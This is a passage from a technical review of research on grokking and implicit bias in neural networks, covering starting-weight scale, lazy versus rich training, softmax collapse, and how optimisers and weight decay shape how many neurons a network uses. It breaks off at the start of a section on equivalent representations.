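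Ungrokking is stronger evidence because Varma and colleagues changed only the training data, and networks that had learned the rule lost it, as predicted. But Tian's theory explains this loss differently, saying that too few training pairs make the general features unstable, so the gradient leads towards features that work only on the training set. Both accounts predict a threshold in the number of pairs, so finding one is not enough to show whether the norm is responsible.

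## The size of the starting weights

Varma and colleagues tested whether the size of the weights matters by changing the number of training pairs. A more direct test is to multiply all the starting weights by a constant before training. The size of this constant often determines how much the network's features change. In lazy training, the features barely change and the network fits its data with the ones it already has, while in rich training it relearns them for the task.

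### Lazy and rich training in a solvable network

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a diagonal linear network simple enough to show the outcome of training at every starting scale. Each input $x_i$ has its own two weights, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and the output is

$$f(x)=\sum_i \beta_i x_i,\qquad \beta_i=u_i^2-v_i^2 .$$

If all the weights start at the same value α, every coefficient $\beta_i$ starts at zero, so changing α does not change the network's initial output.

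As in the two-feature example, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the weight itself. When α is large, tiny relative changes in the weights can fit the data, so each weight scales its gradient by an almost constant factor and the network trains like a one-layer model. When α is small, the weights must grow to many times their starting size, and the coefficient with the strongest gradient becomes much larger than the others.

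Woodworth and colleagues prove that if gradient flow on the squared error reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one that minimises

$$Q_\alpha(\beta)=\alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac z2 .$$

Even without weight decay, α affects which solution training reaches. For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α leads to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| ln|z|, so as α approaches zero, the solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

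The equation from the first section, now written β₁ + 2β₂ = 5, shows both extremes. Setting the derivatives of Q in proportion to the equation's coefficients gives β₁ = 2α² sinh ν and β₂ = 2α² sinh 2ν, where ν is chosen so that β₁ + 2β₂ = 5.

| Starting weight α | β₁ | β₂ | Ordinary norm | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 2.24 | 2.96 |
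| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Limit as α approaches 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The weight u₂ grows only from 10 to 10.05 when α = 10, but about 158-fold, from 0.01 to 1.58, when α = 0.01. All the solutions fit the equation perfectly, but they would give different answers on new inputs.

The sparse limit can be hard to reach. If the equation were β₁ + 1.1β₂ = 5, the sparse solution would be (0, 4.55), but starting from α = 0.01 would still lead to about (1.30, 3.36). Woodworth and colleagues prove that some problems require exponentially small starting weights to get close to the sparse solution, whereas moderately large ones are enough to get close to the lazy solution. Very small weights also slow training down, because the gradient shrinks toward zero as the weights do. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard starting weights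 were close to the boundary between lazy and rich training.

A sparse solution is useful only if the target is sparse. For a target with r nonzero coefficients out of d, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values needs on the order of r log d examples, while the lazy solution needs on the order of d.

The relative sizes of the starting weights matter too, but mainly in lazy training. If the weights for β₁ start twice as large as those for β₂, a large α leads to (2.5, 1.25) instead of (1, 2). The limit for small α is still (0, 2.5). The exception is equally useful features, such as the frequencies in addition modulo a prime, whose relative starting strengths can matter at any scale.

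Woodworth and colleagues found that diagonal networks with three or more layers can reach the sparse limit without exponentially small starting weights. At every depth, that limit is still the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Weight decay, however, penalises smaller powers of the coefficients in deeper networks, so it is not interchangeable with small starting weights.

Training can also be lazy in a wide network with a small initial output, because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output. Jacobs and colleagues point out that imbalance has a similar effect when each coefficient is a product of two separate weights. Gradient flow favours a small ordinary norm if the squares of the two weights start far apart, and a small sum of absolute values if they start nearly equal. No equally general description exists for sign descent, which they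 use as a stand-in for Adam.

### Producing and removing grokking

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues multiplied standard starting weights by a constant factor and looked for grokking on several kinds of data. They reasoned that networks generalise best when the norm of their weights lies in a certain range. As the norm increases, the training loss falls and then stays low, while the test loss falls and then rises again. A network whose norm is above the range can therefore fit its training examples without generalising, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until their norm is within the range.

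They first trained a small "student" network to imitate a "teacher" network of the same design, using 100 training examples. With a factor of 2, the student failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with a decay of 0.03 and generalised quickly with a decay of 1. With a factor of 0.5, it generalised quickly in all three cases.

| Task | Factor with delayed generalisation | Factor without the delay |
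|---|---|---|
| Imitating a teacher network | 2 | 0.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 1,000 training images | Above 1; 9 in one set of runs | 1 |
| Film reviews (IMDb), 1,000 reviews | 6 | 1 |
| Properties of molecules (QM9) | 3 | 1 |
| Addition modulo 113 with a transformer | 1 | 0.8, with the norm held constant |

Some of these comparisons changed more than the starting scale. For molecules, Liu and colleagues used no weight decay at either scale, so the starting scale alone produced the delay. For film reviews, they used a weight decay of 1 with the larger starting weights and none with the standard ones. For modular addition, they reduced the starting weights and also rescaled the weights after every step to keep their norm constant. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

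Their explanation also predicts how long the delay should last. If decay γ is the only influence on the norm after the network has fitted its data, the norm falls from $w_0$ to the useful value $w_c$ in a time

$$t\approx\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}.$$

In the transformers, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay across roughly two orders of magnitude. On the digits, the same relationship held for decays between about 0.1 and 1, but the network generalised sooner than predicted when decay was very weak.

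Modular addition shows grokking even with standard starting weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the useful norm depends on the representation. A network with random embeddings has to learn roughly p² separate cases, while one with well-ordered embeddings has to learn only roughly p and can use smaller weights. Starting weights that suit the random embeddings are therefore too large for the ordered ones. Images of digits are already a fairly good representation, so test accuracy depends much less on learning a better one.

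The explanation does not account for why the norm should matter. In a homogeneous network, scaling up all the weights enlarges the scores without changing which answer scores highest. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* and look for the cause in the path that training follows.

### A sharp switch between two solutions

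Lyu and colleagues study homogeneous networks whose starting weights are a fixed vector $\bar\theta$ multiplied by a large number α. The initial output is zero, and the decay λ is small, falling as a power of α as α increases. For classification, they prove that gradient flow changes its behaviour near the time

$$T=\frac1\lambda\ln\alpha .$$

In the limit of large α, the network at time (1 − c)T, for any fixed c between 0 and 1, gives the same classifications as the largest-margin linear model built on its starting features. These features are the gradients of the output with respect to the weights at the start. At some time between T and (1 + c)T, the direction of the weights comes close to a KKT point of the problem of maximizing the whole network's margin. A parallel theorem for squared error describes a switch from the lazy solution to a KKT point of the problem of fitting the data with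 the smallest weights.

The time T comes from how decay shrinks the starting weights. During the lazy phase,

$$\theta(t)\approx\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar\theta ,$$

so the norm falls a great deal while the direction hardly changes. As long as the factor $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ is large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the data. The factor reaches 1 at time T, and from then on the network can keep fitting the data only by changing direction, which means changing its features. The switch is sharp only compared with the long wait before it, because the theorem allows it to take any fixed fraction of T.

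Lyu and colleagues illustrated the switch by training a model to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5 per cent of its entries. In the lazy phase, the model fits those entries but fills in the others with values close to zero. After the switch, its solution relies on every row being a multiple of the same pattern. The training loss fell within about ten steps, but the test loss fell only after about a million. With their settings (α = 10, a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001), the formula predicts the switch at about 230,000 steps, roughly a quarter of the observed number. The theorem concerns the limit of very large α, so an exact match would be surprising.

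They also trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on 40 per cent of the table for p = 97. It fitted the training pairs within a million steps and generalised after about ten times as many. Increasing the starting scale up to 100-fold or reducing weight decay delayed generalisation further. Too much decay prevented the network from fitting the training pairs. The theorems require smooth networks, so they do not cover ReLU networks, but the results follow the same pattern.

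Moving from lazy to rich training helps only when the target suits the rich solution. Lyu and colleagues trained a diagonal network on 32 points that a randomly chosen direction separated by a wide margin. Such a direction usually involves many coordinates, so it suits the lazy solution rather than the sparse, rich one. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on both training and test data, but with further training its test accuracy dropped to nearly 50 per cent, which they call "misgrokking".

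### Grokking without weight decay

If the lazy phase causes the delay, a network should be able to grok without weight decay, provided something else eventually changes its features. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer on 90 per cent of the table for p = 23, using plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. The network still generalised late, and the norm of its weights rose throughout training.

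Kumar and colleagues separated the effect of laziness from the effect of the weight norm by multiplying the network's output by a constant without changing the starting weights. A larger multiplier makes training lazier, because smaller weight changes are enough to fit the data. They also subtracted the network's initial output and adjusted the step size so that early training ran at a similar speed for different multipliers. For the network trained on digits with enlarged starting weights, reducing the multiplier to 0.0001 removed the delay. In the transformer design that Nanda and colleagues had used for modular addition, a multiplier of 0.15 almost removed it. The size of the starting weights therefore matters at least partly because it controls how lazy training is.

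In *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025), the relevant quantity is the size of the starting weights relative to the target, which is why enlarging the target can also remove the delay.

A lazy network groks only if its starting features are also poorly suited to the task and there is enough data to learn better ones. Kumar and colleagues varied this fit in a network with random inputs. Their targets were the patterns that its starting features could represent, ranked from easiest to hardest. With the easiest pattern, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the test loss fell late, and with the 100th, the network never generalised.

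Kumar and colleagues also studied a task in which the target was the square of one direction in the input, while the neurons responded mainly linearly. With D input dimensions, a lazy network needs a number of examples proportional to D² to learn this target, whereas a rich one needs far fewer. When the number of examples was between these two amounts, the network first fitted a linear function to them, which raised the test loss, and later turned its weights towards the right direction. When the starting features suited the task less well, the delay was longer but the final test loss was lower. They attribute this to the network having to learn better features.

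Many other networks fail to grok without decay, which these results do not explain. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces many of these failures to rounding. The cross-entropy loss uses the softmax to turn scores into probabilities. To get the probability of the correct answer, the softmax divides the exponential of that answer's score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct score leads the others by about 20, the other terms are too small to change the sum. The computed loss and the gradient on the correct answer's score are then exactly zero.

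Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In their networks without weight decay, test accuracy stopped rising when collapse began. Using 64-bit arithmetic in the softmax delayed both the collapse and the plateau in accuracy. With less training data, collapse came before any generalisation. Deliberately setting the gradient on the correct answers' scores to zero also stopped generalisation.

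They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x\ge 0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x<0.\end{cases}$$

With this change, a network trained on 40 per cent of the table for p = 113 grokked without weight decay, while its norm rose substantially. With the ordinary softmax, it had stayed at chance. The new function prevents rounding errors, but it also makes the gradient shrink much more slowly as the scores grow. Comparing 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic isolates the effect of rounding better, but the extra precision was not enough to produce grokking with this amount of data.

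Prieto and colleagues also offer an explanation for the delay. A network that has fitted its training pairs can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by enlarging all its scores. They found that the gradient then points largely in the direction that enlarges the scores. When they removed that part of the gradient, the network generalised without the long delay. Their explanation fits the lazy account, because a network that only enlarges its scores is not learning new features, but it attributes the delay to the loss function instead of the starting weights.

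### What this leaves for weight decay

These experiments show that a network can generalise late without weight decay or a falling norm. They do not refute circuit efficiency, which compares weights at equal scores. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relation between the norm and delayed generalisation as still unclear.

The role of weight decay is clearest when the starting weights are large. Decay shrinks them until the network has to change its features, and the strength of the decay determines how long this takes. Boursier and colleagues describe decay as triggering or speeding up the change from lazy to rich training, which otherwise tends to happen later and less sharply. The network that Lyu and colleagues trained on addition modulo 97 also reached perfect test accuracy without decay, but its accuracy rose gradually.

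With cross-entropy, decay may also prevent softmax collapse by limiting the scores. It must have another role too, because networks trained on squared error have no softmax, yet decay is still important for learning features in Tian's analysis of such networks. It is unclear why Lyu and colleagues' network avoided collapse while Prieto and colleagues' did not, since both were trained on 40 per cent of the table with cross-entropy. The two setups differed in depth and modulus, and possibly in optimiser.

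The ordinary norm of the weights may not be the most informative measure of a solution. In the multiplication-table example, as in two-layer linear networks, minimising this norm amounts to minimising a sum of singular values. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) extends the study of grokking to other measures.

### Composing functions or copying answers

The starting scale can also affect which rule a transformer applies to new combinations. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions by Reasoning or Memorizing*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences that contained a number followed by two instructions, each of which was add 5, add 1, subtract 2 or subtract 8. The correct output normally came from carrying out both instructions, so 50 followed by "add 5" and "add 1" gave 56.

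Of the 16 ordered pairs of instructions, 14 followed this rule in training. For the pair "subtract 2, subtract 8", the training data gave a total change of −6 instead of −10. Zhang and colleagues left the reverse pair, "subtract 8, subtract 2", out of training. Given that pair and the number 50, a network that composes the two instructions should output 40, while one that copies the −6 should output 44.

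Small starting weights led to composition and larger ones to copying. In deeper networks, still larger weights led to poor accuracy even on new numbers with instruction pairs seen in training. GPT-2, a language model, showed a similar trend when trained on the same task. For the smaller transformers, Zhang and colleagues tried nine step sizes, kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers and averaged over three random seeds. Their results therefore show which solution a network can reach at each scale, but don't measure how often it does so.

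The internal computations differed too. In two-layer networks that composed, the first layer combined the number with each instruction separately, and the second combined the results. In those that copied, the first layer merged the two instructions in a way that ignored their order, and the second added the number. A network that composes has to learn four functions, whereas one that merges the instructions has to learn ten, one for each unordered pair. With small starting weights, the input weights of many neurons in the first attention layer clustered in a few directions, and the embeddings arranged the numbers in order.

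Copying, which Zhang and colleagues describe as memorisation, also follows a regularity in the data. Applying additions and subtractions in either order gives the same result, so all the other pairs in the training set had the same answers as their reverses. Both solutions fit the training data, and the starting scale influenced which regularity the network extended to the missing pair. Merrill and colleagues' transformer also learned that order does not matter in addition before it learned to add.

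The evidence from less artificial tasks is harder to interpret because weight decay varied along with the size of the starting weights. Zhang and colleagues compared small starting weights and strong decay with large starting weights and weak decay on SCAN and COGS, two tests of combining known commands or phrases. Small weights with strong decay did better on both. On COGS with 20,000 training examples, both settings exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences but differed considerably on new kinds. On PrOntoQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, small weights with a decay of 0.1 also led to faster learning and better generalisation than large weights with a decay of 0.01.

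Because the starting scale and weight decay changed together, these comparisons do not show how much of the benefit came from the starting scale. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger decay, within limits, also favoured composition in the instruction task. Training all four combinations of starting scale and decay would separate their effects.

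## How many neurons carry the solution

Two networks can use the same algorithm but spread it over very different numbers of neurons. In a ReLU network, the loss and the weight penalty often don't determine this number. Suppose we replace one hidden neuron with two copies and divide all their incoming and outgoing weights by √2. Each copy supplies half of the original output, and the squares of the weights add up to the same total. The loss and the penalty are therefore the same for both versions, so which one the network ends up with depends on how training moves the weights.

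Sager and colleagues studied this choice in a recent preprint by training networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons on 60 per cent of the table for p = 31. Their standard method was Adam with a step size of 0.001 and a coupled weight decay of 0.001, which is added to the gradient before Adam rescales it.

### Counting the neurons in use

For each neuron j in the first hidden layer, let $a_j$ be the Euclidean length of its outgoing weights. The participation ratio of a layer with n neurons is

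$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{n\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

The ratio equals 1 if all the lengths are the same and 1/n if only one of the n neurons has any outgoing weight. Multiplying it by n gives the effective number of neurons. Four neurons with lengths 4, 4, 0 and 0 have a ratio of 64/(4 × 32) = 0.5, or two effective neurons. With lengths 4, 2, 1 and 1, the ratio is 64/(4 × 22) = 0.73, or 2.9 effective neurons.

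Standard training gave a ratio of 0.60, or about 154 effective neurons out of 256. About 84 neurons were nearly unused, meaning their outgoing weights were less than a tenth as long as the layer's average.

A ReLU neuron can have larger outgoing weights and smaller incoming ones without computing anything different, so outgoing weights alone can be misleading. Sager and colleagues therefore also weighted the length of each neuron's outgoing weight vector by the neuron's average activity and, as a separate check, removed each neuron in turn to see how much the correct answer's score changed. These checks gave ratios of 0.34 and 0.42, or about 88 and 108 effective neurons, so the exact count depends on the measure.

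### Giving every neuron an equal gradient

During standard training, some neurons receive much larger gradients than others. To test whether this makes the circuit small, Sager and colleagues changed the size of each neuron's gradient and kept its direction. If $g_j$ is the loss gradient on neuron j's incoming weights and $\bar g$ is the average gradient size in the layer, the new gradient is

$$\tilde g_j=\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}\Big((1-\beta)\|g_j\|+\beta\,\bar g\Big).$$

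Setting β = 0 leaves each neuron's gradient unchanged, and β = 1 makes all the gradients the same size. If two neurons have gradients of size 3 and 1, β = 1 changes both sizes to 2, and β = 0.5 changes them to 2.5 and 1.5. Adam then uses the new gradients.

| | Standard training | Equal gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Nearly unused neurons | 84 | 0 |
| Participation ratio weighted by activity | 0.34 | 0.81 |
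| Participation ratio from removing neurons | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |

The norm of all the weights and the average margin differed by less than 3 per cent between the two kinds of network, as the example with two copies suggests. Spreading the computation over more neurons doesn't always reduce accuracy. With 2,048 neurons per layer, both kinds of network reached 99.8 per cent accuracy, although those trained the standard way used only about a sixth of the layer and those trained with equal gradients used nearly all of it.

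Both kinds of network also appear to use the same Fourier algorithm. When Sager and colleagues fitted waves in a + b − c to the scores on the training pairs, the waves alone gave the right answer for every unseen pair. But the waves explained only 57 per cent of the variation in the scores after standard training and 42 per cent with equal gradients. The unexplained part differed between random seeds, so it probably isn't a second algorithm that the networks share.

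The features changed slightly too. When only the six strongest of the 15 frequencies were kept, test accuracy was 86 per cent after standard training but 69 per cent with equal gradients, so the network trained with equal gradients relied on more frequencies. Its neurons were also more specialised. On average, a neuron's strongest frequency held 88 per cent of the energy in its input weights, compared with 67 per cent after standard training.

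A circuit becomes small when the same neurons keep receiving small gradients, even if those neurons were picked at random. Since a neuron might receive a small gradient because it has little to contribute, Sager and colleagues fixed a set of unequal gradient sizes and assigned them to neurons at random for a whole run. The participation ratio of the outgoing weights closely followed that of the assigned gradients. When they instead took the sizes from standard training and shuffled them among the neurons at every step, the ratio rose to 0.99. Multiplying the starting weights by factors from 0.5 to 4 had little effect, leaving the ratio between 0.59 and 0.61.

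A linear model shows why equal gradients can largely erase a head start. In the earlier example, two equally useful features start at 0.01 and 0.001, and the ratio between them never changes, so the larger one supplies 91 per cent of the output. With equal gradients, both features' weights grow by the same amount, and the larger one ends up supplying only 55 per cent. Sager and colleagues prove this for any number of features that start small enough. The model has no weight decay, though, and without equal gradients its participation ratio stays constant. It therefore can't explain why the participation ratio in the real networks started near 1 and fell.

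### Gradient size against weight decay

The fall comes from how Adam combines the gradient with weight decay. Because Adam rescales its input, multiplying the whole input by a constant hardly changes the steps. With coupled decay, the input for neuron j is $g_j+\lambda w_j$. If the gradient is much smaller than $\lambda w_j$, Adam still takes a full-sized step, but the step mostly shrinks the weights.

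Sager and colleagues propose that a neuron stays in use if its gradient is large relative to the part of its update that doesn't come from the gradient. They tested this by rescaling the two parts separately. Let $s_j=\bar g/\|g_j\|$ be the factor that equalises neuron j's gradient. Dividing the decay by $s_j$ changes the ratio of gradient to decay just as much as multiplying the gradient by $s_j$. Multiplying both by $s_j$ leaves the ratio as it was. They ran the same test on two other parts of the update, with five seeds for each result:

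| Part of the update that competes with the gradient | Standard | Gradient rescaled | Other part rescaled | Both rescaled, ratio unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled weight decay | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Adam's ε, in a transformer | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Decay of a trainable gain | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

For coupled decay, the participation ratios in the table fit the condition well. Rescaling the decay alone spread the computation across neurons as much as equalising the gradients did, but equalising the gradients did not spread it when the decay changed with them.

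AdamW, which uses decoupled decay, rescales only the loss gradient, so a neuron with a small but steady gradient gets roughly the same push as a neuron with a large one. In the sign-descent version of the two-feature example, decoupled decay left both features in use, while coupled decay removed one. The network with 256-neuron layers had a participation ratio of 0.91 with AdamW, and equal gradients raised it to 0.96. The proposed condition does not explain this remaining difference. The AdamW and coupled-decay runs also used different decay coefficients, because AdamW led to grokking within 20,000 epochs only at a decay of 1, the largest of the four values tested.

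AdamW can still leave neurons unused if their gradients become extremely small. Once the typical gradient is far below the constant ε in Adam's divisor, the update becomes approximately

$$\Delta w_j=-\eta\left(\frac{\hat m_j}{\varepsilon}+\lambda w_j\right).$$

The size of the gradient matters again because the average gradient $\hat m_j$ must now balance $\varepsilon\lambda w_j$. This happened in a transformer with 4,096 hidden neurons, where the typical gradient fell below a hundredth of ε. The condition explains only about half of the effect here, since the participation ratio rose to 0.82 even when the balance between the gradient and ε stayed the same. When Sager and colleagues applied decay only to the weight matrices, as most current training code does, ε no longer dominated and standard training gave a participation ratio of 0.82.

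The gain in the table is a trainable number that multiplies a neuron's input. It is usually part of layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. A gain has its own gradient and decay, so equalising only the gradients on the incoming weights changed nothing. The spread in the table appeared when Sager and colleagues also equalised the gradients on the gains and outgoing weights, or adjusted the decay of both. The gain may also favour small circuits because it adds another factor to the product that determines a neuron's contribution. In the reparameterised models discussed earlier, decay on more factors led to sparser solutions.

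### When the circuit becomes small

To find out when neurons drop out, Sager and colleagues measured the participation ratio every 50 epochs in five new runs of standard training. All five networks fitted the training pairs by epoch 100, when the ratio was still at least 0.997. Test accuracy reached 95 per cent between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, and by then the ratio had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67. It changed by at most 0.05 during the rest of the 20,000 epochs.

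The circuit therefore becomes small during the grokking delay, while the network is learning the rule. Merrill and colleagues similarly found that, in sparse parity, the weights of a few neurons grew and those of most others shrank shortly before test accuracy rose.

The small circuit stayed the same size when training continued to 200,000 epochs, so it isn't an intermediate stage on the way to a larger one. But it still depends on the training method after the network has learned the rule. When Sager and colleagues switched a trained network to equal gradients, the ratio rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs, and test accuracy stayed above 98 per cent. The opposite switch worked much more slowly. After 30,000 epochs of standard training, one network's ratio had dropped from 0.99 to 0.72 and was still falling.

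### Comparing optimisers

Sager and colleagues then replaced Adam with eight other optimisers, which differ in the groups of weights they rescale together. Each result is an average over three seeds.

| Optimiser | What it rescales together | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Each weight separately | 0.60 |
| LARS | A whole layer | 0.61 |
| RMSProp | Each weight separately | 0.47 |
| LAMB | Each weight, then the layer | 0.54 |
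| Adafactor | Each weight, from row and column averages | 0.52 |
| Lion | Each weight, keeping only the sign | 0.54 |
| Muon | A whole weight matrix | 0.52 |
| Shampoo | A whole weight matrix | 0.56 |
| Nero | The weights into one neuron | 0.99 |

Only Nero spread the computation over nearly all the neurons. In a separate experiment, Sager and colleagues equalised the average gradient between groups of neurons but kept the differences within each group. Groups of eight or more gave almost the same ratio as standard training. With four neurons in each group the ratio rose to 0.70, and with two it rose to 0.75, but it reached 0.99 only when every neuron was equalised separately. Both results suggest that each neuron needs its own scaling factor.

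However, the comparison with Nero is confounded because Nero used no weight decay, while the other eight optimisers used coupled decay. If neurons drop out because decay outweighs their gradients, Nero's neurons might have stayed in use only because there was no decay. Another optimiser, Adam-mini, also uses one scaling factor per neuron, but it applies it to the gradient and the coupled decay together, and its ratio was only 0.59. Running Nero with coupled decay added after its rescaling would show how much the missing decay matters.

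Three seeds are enough to distinguish 0.99 from 0.60, because the standard deviation between standard runs was only about 0.02. They are less reliable for ranking optimisers with similar ratios. Adam's ratio stayed between 0.53 and 0.63 across three step sizes and two strengths of coupled decay, and the stronger decay always gave the lower ratio.

### Other tasks and a language model

Equalising gradients substantially raised the participation ratio in all but one of the settings where standard training left many neurons unused. The ratio rose from 0.43 to 0.99 for modular multiplication, from 0.70 to 0.97 for permutations of five objects, and from 0.15 to 0.96 for a version of sparse parity that the network learned without delay. The exception was the network with layer normalisation, where equalising only the gradients on the incoming weights left the ratio at about 0.37. The ratio did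 not change in a transformer of the kind that Nanda and colleagues studied, or in a network trained on handwritten digits, because standard training already gave ratios of 0.96 and 0.99. A small circuit is therefore not a general feature of trained networks, or even of networks that grok.

Sager and colleagues also trained a language model with 30 million weights on short stories. With Adam and coupled decay, 24 per cent of the neurons in its hidden layers were nearly unused. Adjusting the decay to each neuron's gradient reduced this to 1.3 per cent and lowered the loss on new text from 1.378 to 1.367. AdamW left 0.9 per cent nearly unused, with a loss of 1.330. The small circuits that coupled decay produces may be less common in language models trained with AdamW.

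### Robustness, pruning and learning a new task

The number of neurons in use affects what happens when some of them fail. Suppose the correct answer's score is a sum of separate non-negative contributions, one from each neuron, and each neuron fails with probability ρ. Sager and colleagues show that the score's standard deviation, as a fraction of its average, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\cdot\mathrm{PR}}},$$

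where the participation ratio now measures the contributions. If half the neurons fail, this is about 10 per cent with 108 effective neurons and 7 per cent with 205, the counts obtained by removing neurons one at a time.

They tested both kinds of trained network by deleting neurons, by pruning, and by further training on new tasks. In the table, deletion tolerance is the average test accuracy as the share of deleted neurons rises from 0 to 80 per cent.

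| Test | Standard training | Equal gradients | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion tolerance, neurons removed at random | 0.67 | 0.77 | – |
| Deletion tolerance, largest outgoing weights removed first | 0.33 | 0.58 | – |
| Share removable, smallest outgoing weights first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% | – |
| Epochs to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

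The network with equal gradients withstood deletion better, but the standard network was easier to prune and learned subtraction more than twice as fast. The deletion results come from three seeds, the pruning and multiplication results from five, and the subtraction results from ten.

Subtraction uses the same frequencies as addition but combines them differently, and the nearly unused neurons seem to be available to learn the new combination. When Sager and colleagues removed those neurons before training on subtraction, the standard network needed 1,204 epochs instead of 652, losing about two thirds of its advantage in that experiment. The standard network had no advantage on a task that kept the sum and only relabelled the answers. Multiplication needs different features, and both networks learned it more slowly than a new network did.

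Tolerance to random deletion seems to depend on how the outgoing weights are distributed rather than on how training produced that distribution. Sager and colleagues also spread the outgoing weights by fixing their lengths directly, without changing the gradients. The resulting networks tolerated random deletion as well as those trained with equal gradients, and were similarly slow to transfer to subtraction.

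A network can have nearly equal outgoing weights without needing every neuron. In another test, Sager and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least damage on the training pairs. Keeping test accuracy at 95 per cent took an average of 70 neurons after standard training, 155 after training with equal gradients and 24 in a network with a decaying gain. A network trained with AdamW needed only 77, although its participation ratio was 0.93. The participation ratio is therefore a poor guide to the size of the smallest circuit that can do the task. How a network is trained also affects the circuit that researchers find by pruning it.

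### The same features with different efficiency

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, found a similar result when they compared networks that grokked with networks that generalised steadily, on two tasks. Both kinds learned the same features but could differ greatly in how efficiently they encoded them. During one stage of steady training, the networks could be compressed further with a proportional increase in loss. This trade-off allowed compression by a factor of 25 relative to the base model, five times as much as in the networks that grokked.

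In the networks that grokked, compressibility peaked immediately after the long plateau in test accuracy, which is roughly when the circuit finished shrinking in Sager and colleagues' experiments. Both studies support the main point that networks can learn the same features but use different amounts of resources for them. Sager and colleagues provide stronger evidence about the cause, because they changed the gradient sizes while keeping the data, starting weights and optimiser the same.

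### A limit on the number of distinct neurons

*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) presents a theorem about another way a wide network can come to use fewer neurons. The theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error with weight decay and random noise in every step. If two neurons' incoming weights and biases point in the same direction, their activities are multiples of each other, so one neuron could replace both. The paper defines effective width as the number of different directions.

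They consider an infinitely wide network after unlimited training, and then let the noise approach zero. In this limit, the number of directions K satisfies

$$K\le 2\mathcal P-1,$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the number of ways in which a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups, including the case where all of them are on one side. For nine points in a plane, no three of them on a line, $\mathcal P$ is 37, so even an infinitely wide network ends with at most 73 directions. Any two of these directions also produce different patterns of positive, zero and negative neuron inputs on the training data.

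The bound holds for any positive strength of weight decay, although stronger decay makes the learned function flatter. It also holds for almost any distribution of starting weights, because the noise eventually removes their influence. This differs from most modular-addition results, where the starting weights helped determine the final features. However, the theorem assumes unlimited training time for the noise to remove that influence. Its proof also uses smoothed versions of the ReLU and assumes that the distribution of the weights converges as the noise vanishes.

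Liang and colleagues illustrated the result by training 1,000 neurons on nine points with a weight decay of 0.01. After two million steps, the neurons that still had noticeable weights had gathered around a few directions, with less than 0.05 degrees between neurons in the same group. The researchers used very small starting weights and added no noise beyond the random choice of training examples. Small starting weights alone can make neurons align early in training, so this experiment cannot show that the theorem's mechanism caused the grouping.

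A layer can have a low effective width and a high participation ratio. If 256 neurons all point in one direction and have equal outgoing weights, the effective width is 1, but the participation ratio, also 1, corresponds to 256 effective neurons. The theorem is therefore consistent with the layer being almost fully used under equal gradients.

The bound would also be too loose to be useful for modular addition. With one-hot inputs and p = 31, a neuron can give each value of the first number a positive or negative input independently of the others. This alone allows about a billion ways to divide the training pairs, so the bound would exceed two billion directions, far more than the layer's 256 neurons.

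## Networks that compute the same function with different representations

Two networks that give identical outputs on every input have the same loss, so the loss alone does not determine which representation training selects. That depends on weight decay, the starting weights and gradient noise, the random variation from estimating the gradient on a few examples at a time.

### Inserting a matrix and its inverse

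A linear network with one hidden layer computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden representation of x is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)=W_2W_1 .$$

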